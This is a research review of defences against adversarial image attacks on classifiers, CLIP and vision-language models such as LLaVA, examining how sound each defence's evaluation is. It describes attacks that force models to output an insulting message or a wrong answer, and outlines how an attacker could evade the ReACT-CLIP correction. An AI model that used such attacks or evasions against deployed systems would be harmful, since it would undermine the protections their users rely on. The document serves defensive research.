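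These patterns may have the same cause. Interpolating between the rows, the ordinary network with MeanSparse does about as well at 2/255 as it would without it at 1.8/255, and the adversarially trained network with MeanSparse does about as well at 8/255 as it would without it at 7.5/255. So at these budgets, MeanSparse acts like a slight reduction in the attacker's budget. That helps the adversarially trained network at 8/255, where its accuracy falls gradually, by about five points per step. It doesn't help the ordinary network there, because that network's accuracy reaches zero at a much smaller budget. Amini and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the method only for adversarially trained networks. The attack also did not account for MeanSparse's zero gradients, so even the ordinary network's gains at 1/255 and 2/255 may be too high.

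Stochastic resonance, which averages a network's features over slightly shifted copies of the image, appears to do far better. Lao and colleagues added it to ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. It raised accuracy from 48.09% to 62.08% against perturbations of size 1/255. Accuracy with the defence fell to 42.52% at 4/255 and 25.77% at 8/255. The undefended network's accuracy on clean images was 72.9%.

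Lao and colleagues don't say how this network was pre-trained, but it almost certainly had ordinary training. They report that the defence recovers 55.8% of the accuracy lost at 4/255, which implies that the network scored only about 4% at that budget without it. The adversarially trained ViT-B/16 that Reznik and colleagues tested scored 49.7% at the same budget.

But the attack on ViT-Small was probably weak, because 48% at 1/255 is surprisingly high for a network with no defence. Amini's ordinary network scored about the same at that budget on CIFAR-10, where an attacker has 49 times fewer pixels to change. Lao's results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 also suggest a weak attack. The undefended network's accuracy was 15.2% at 1/255 and still 8.5% at 8/255, where an effective attack should reduce it to almost zero.

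There is also no sign that these attacks accounted for the averaging. Lao and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on an ImageNet ViT-Small, but only to measure correlations. They report accuracy under adaptive attack only for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Their most striking result is for MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. They took weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 8/255, the defence raised accuracy from 0.03% to 65.38%. If that figure were reliable, 49 shifted copies would have made an ordinary network more robust than a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained without extra data (57.20%). The FGSM results give reason to doubt it, because accuracy with the defence stayed level as the budget grew (74.05% at 2/255, 73.99% at 4/255 and 74.08% at 8/255), which is one of the standard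 warning signs of a failing attack.

A rough calculation suggests that averaging would not protect Amini's ordinary network from an adaptive attack. With the correlations that Lao and colleagues measured, averaging shrinks the error in the features by only about half. If that is like halving the attacker's budget, an attack at 8/255 becomes one at 4/255, which still reduces the network to 0% accuracy. This estimate overstates the benefit of averaging, because halving the budget would raise the adversarially trained network in the table by about 20 points, while averaging has gained two to six points on such networks under adaptive attacks.

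### Replacing adversarial training or adding to it

A few methods can partly replace adversarial training. An ordinary classifier with diffusion purification is about as robust on CIFAR-10 as Mądry's adversarially trained network, and one with a denoiser and randomised smoothing can be certified robust to small perturbations. However, both methods rely on another large network, which also has to be trained.

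Averaging predictions over altered copies of the input most clearly adds to adversarial training. It gained about two points on CIFAR-10 in Pérez and colleagues' test. Under stronger attacks, the anti-adversary defence and the stable neural ODE added nothing, and neither did MeanSparse on the record-setting CIFAR-10 network.

To find out whether two defences add up, researchers need to test each one alone and then both together. Lao and colleagues did this with CLIP, measuring how well an image still matched its caption after an attack. The measure was cosine similarity, which was 0.302 for clean images:

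| Similarity under attack | No averaging | 9 copies | 25 copies | 49 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | −0.025 | 0.064 | 0.145 | 0.179 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 0.249 |

The attack lowers similarity by 0.327. Averaging alone recovers 62% of that loss, adversarial training alone recovers 49%, and the two together recover 84%, so neither method made the other redundant in this experiment. The separate recoveries can't simply add up, because they total 111%. The combined recovery is close to the 81% that would result if averaging removed 62% of the loss remaining after adversarial training.

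The test used only 500 images and a ten-step attack, and Lao and colleagues don't say that the attack accounted for the averaging. Averaging alone looks much better against an attacker who ignores it, so an adaptive attack would probably reduce its contribution.

### Protecting CLIP

CLIP is an obvious candidate for inference-time defences because retraining it takes a lot of compute. To classify an image, CLIP converts the image and a short phrase naming each class into vectors, called embeddings. It then picks the class whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the image's. This works even for classes CLIP wasn't specifically trained to recognise, an ability that adversarial training on a narrower dataset can damage.

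Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise that takes less compute than adversarial training from scratch. FARE (2024) fine-tunes only CLIP's image encoder, on attacked ImageNet images, so that each attacked image gets nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean one. FARE needs no labels, whereas the older TeCoA (2022) trains the encoder to match each attacked image with the name of its labeled class.

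*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) introduces a defence that leaves the encoder alone and corrects each image's embedding. It relies on the observation that embeddings of attacked images tend to be stable under weak noise but move a lot under stronger noise:

1. Add weak noise to the image and measure how far the embedding moves, then do the same with stronger noise.
2. Divide the difference between the two distances by the smaller one to get r. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.5, r is 1.5.
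3. Average the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image, using noise with standard deviation 0.03 + 0.042r. In the example, this is 0.093.
4. Change the original image slightly by moving, blurring and recolouring it, and compute J, a measure of how much the class probabilities change.
5. If r + J is at least 0.7, move the embedding towards the average and beyond it, to twice the distance. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

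The last step is meant to protect clean images, and it left unchanged 95% of those that CLIP classified correctly. The whole procedure takes 14 passes through the image encoder and uses no gradients.

The developers compared it with other defences on twelve datasets, using ten-step PGD. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
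| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (fine-tuned) | 43.2% | 26.4% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| FARE (fine-tuned) | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defend-CLIP, with a fixed noise level | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

ReACT-CLIP scores far higher than fine-tuning, both on clean images and under attack, but the attacks on it targeted CLIP without the defence. These included the longer PGD runs and AutoAttack, under which it scored between 58% and 64%. The developers acknowledge this and defend it as realistic, because an attacker may have the public CLIP weights without knowing what a user has added. Most of the rival inference-time defences for CLIP are tested the same way.

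The fine-tuned encoders seem to have been attacked using their own weights, since examples made for another network would be unlikely to have reduced their accuracy to nearly 0%. The table therefore compares a white-box test of fine-tuning with a transfer test of the correction, and can't show which is more robust. FARE's gain of 19 points at 1/255, which comes with a 12-point loss in clean accuracy, is small but much better supported.

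The developers' analysis of an error in earlier evaluations gives another reason for caution. Earlier researchers had attacked every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassified, and corrections of this kind then turned many of the wrong answers into right ones. At the most extreme settings, this happened to about two thirds of the images CLIP had originally misclassified, and measured accuracy under attack reached 85.3%, well above CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. Without the attack, the same correction fixed hardly any of the misclassified images.

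The attack pushes an embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. A correction that reverses the push can therefore find the right answer even when CLIP misclassified the original image. To avoid counting such cases, ReACT-CLIP attacked only images that CLIP classified correctly. The method may still get much of its accuracy from the direction of the attack. That would explain why its accuracy stays near 60% at attack strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, since a stronger push is easier to detect and reverse.

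An attacker who knows about the correction could avoid triggering it by searching for a perturbation that fools CLIP while keeping r + J below 0.7. The attacker could also average gradients over the noisy copies and attack the corrected embedding directly. Without a test of this kind, ReACT-CLIP's 60% is evidence of protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

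A fine-tuned encoder can also replace the original one in a larger system. Models such as LLaVA feed the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In such systems, letting the language model reason for longer before it answers can serve as another kind of inference-time defence.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether reasoning models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. Longer reasoning pushed many text attacks' success rate towards zero. It helped less on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images perturbed at 16/255 to fool commercial models, where the success rate against the model o1-v fell only from 46% to 39%.

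McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*. Reasoning can help a model follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image", but only if the model still represents the attacked image well enough to apply the instruction. They therefore propose that extra computation at inference helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the training data. Adversarial training increases that resemblance, so models that are already robust should gain the most.

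In one example of the problem, they gave several models an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and passed each model's description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to name the bird. The ordinary LLaVA model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" with or without extended reasoning. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

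For their main experiments, McDonald and colleagues compared three models of the same family:

- LLaVA-v1.5, with no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA, whose image encoder had adversarial fine-tuning at 2/255.
- Delta2-LLaVA, with adversarial training at 8/255 during both CLIP pretraining and the later training on visual instructions.

On four attacked captioning and question-answering benchmarks, their average scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

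### White-box tests

In one experiment, the models had to describe a picture of baseball players that also contained an insulting message. A white-box PGD attack at 16/255 tried to make each model repeat the message. McDonald and colleagues measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model gives the message a low probability, with and without an instruction to ignore text in the image:

| Model | Attacker's loss after 300 steps, no instruction | With instruction |
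|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Only the most robust model clearly benefits, as the hypothesis predicts. But the effect depends on an artificial setup in which the researchers started the model's answer with a correct description, so the model only had to stop there. Without this prepared start, the instruction made no model more robust. With random words in its place, Delta2-LLaVA's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. The comparison also uses one image and two runs per setting.

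Another experiment asked for the shape, colour or texture of an object in four images. For a picture of a football, the attacker tried to force the answer "cube". The defence was an instruction to trust the accompanying text over the image, followed by a sentence saying that the ball was round, repeated up to five times. McDonald and colleagues counted the PGD steps before the attack succeeded, up to a limit of 100:

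| Model | 16/255, no added text | 16/255, five repeats | 64/255, no added text | 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | No success | No success | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Again, the more robust models gain more. At 64/255, only Delta2-LLaVA gains much. FARE-LLaVA gains more at 16/255, which is closer to the budget used in its training. Repeating random words instead of the sentence helped Delta2-LLaVA much less, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the result.

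This is still far from a usable defence. The added sentence contains the correct answer, which a real defender wouldn't know. Most of Delta2-LLaVA's gain came from the first copy of the sentence, which raised the count to 50.8 steps, and four more copies added only 12 more. A higher step count means only that an attack takes longer, and the image it produces after 63 steps still fools the model. The attack budget of 64/255 is also a quarter of the pixel range, large enough that the successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA visibly turned the ball into something like a cube, so "cube" was no longer clearly wrong.

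### Reasoning about attacked photographs

McDonald and colleagues then returned to the Attack-Bard pictures and asked models to classify them with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
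| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

(The last two models chose among 1,000 classes, the others among 30.)

McDonald and colleagues report a statistically significant benefit on attacked images only for FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA, but they use a strict threshold of p < 0.01. The ordinary LLaVA model's gain has a p-value of 0.042, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Reasoning corrected a net 13 images for LLaVA, 19 for FARE-LLaVA and 22 for Delta2-LLaVA. With 200 images, those differences are too small to rank the three models with confidence. The results for the two large models are more persuasive, because they show that size alone does not make reasoning effective on attacked images.

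Another, simpler reading of the table is that the robustness in this test came from adversarial training, while reasoning improved accuracy in general. The attack did not lower the accuracy of Delta2-LLaVA, which scored 62.0% on both clean and attacked pictures. Reasoning then raised both scores by about the same amount, just as it improves answers about ordinary photographs. The combination is useful in practice, but this result isn't evidence that reasoning helps a model resist attacks.

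The last experiment used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder with the FARE method and had the model generate a set number of reasoning tokens, up to several thousand. Longer reasoning clearly improved accuracy on attacked pictures with the fine-tuned encoder but gave little benefit with the original one. For an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times and led to the correct answer. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that there was no snout, and the answer was wrong.

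### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis would be weakened if an ordinary model gained as much from longer reasoning as a robust one did under the same attack, or if gains stopped growing as models became more robust. McDonald and colleagues found a case of the second when they fine-tuned the InternVL encoder with several perturbation budgets. The versions trained with smaller budgets were the most accurate on attacked images when the model hardly reasoned, but those trained at 4/255 gained less from longer reasoning. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the improvement that reasoning could have brought. That is plausible, but it means that greater initial robustness doesn't always lead to greater gains.

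The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because nobody has measured how closely an attacked image resembles the training data. McDonald and colleagues use the perturbation budget and the amount of adversarial training as proxies for this resemblance. If a robust model failed to benefit from reasoning, a defender of the hypothesis could still say that the attacked images were too unlike the training data. The prediction would be much easier to test with an independent measure of resemblance, fixed before the experiment.

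The most important missing test is a white-box attack on a model that reasons at length. The white-box experiments lengthened the prompt instead of the reasoning, and the InternVL experiments used images made in advance to fool other models. An attacker with the weights of the fine-tuned InternVL could optimize a new image against the encoder and the reasoning together. If longer reasoning still helped against that attack, it would be much stronger evidence that the two approaches add up.
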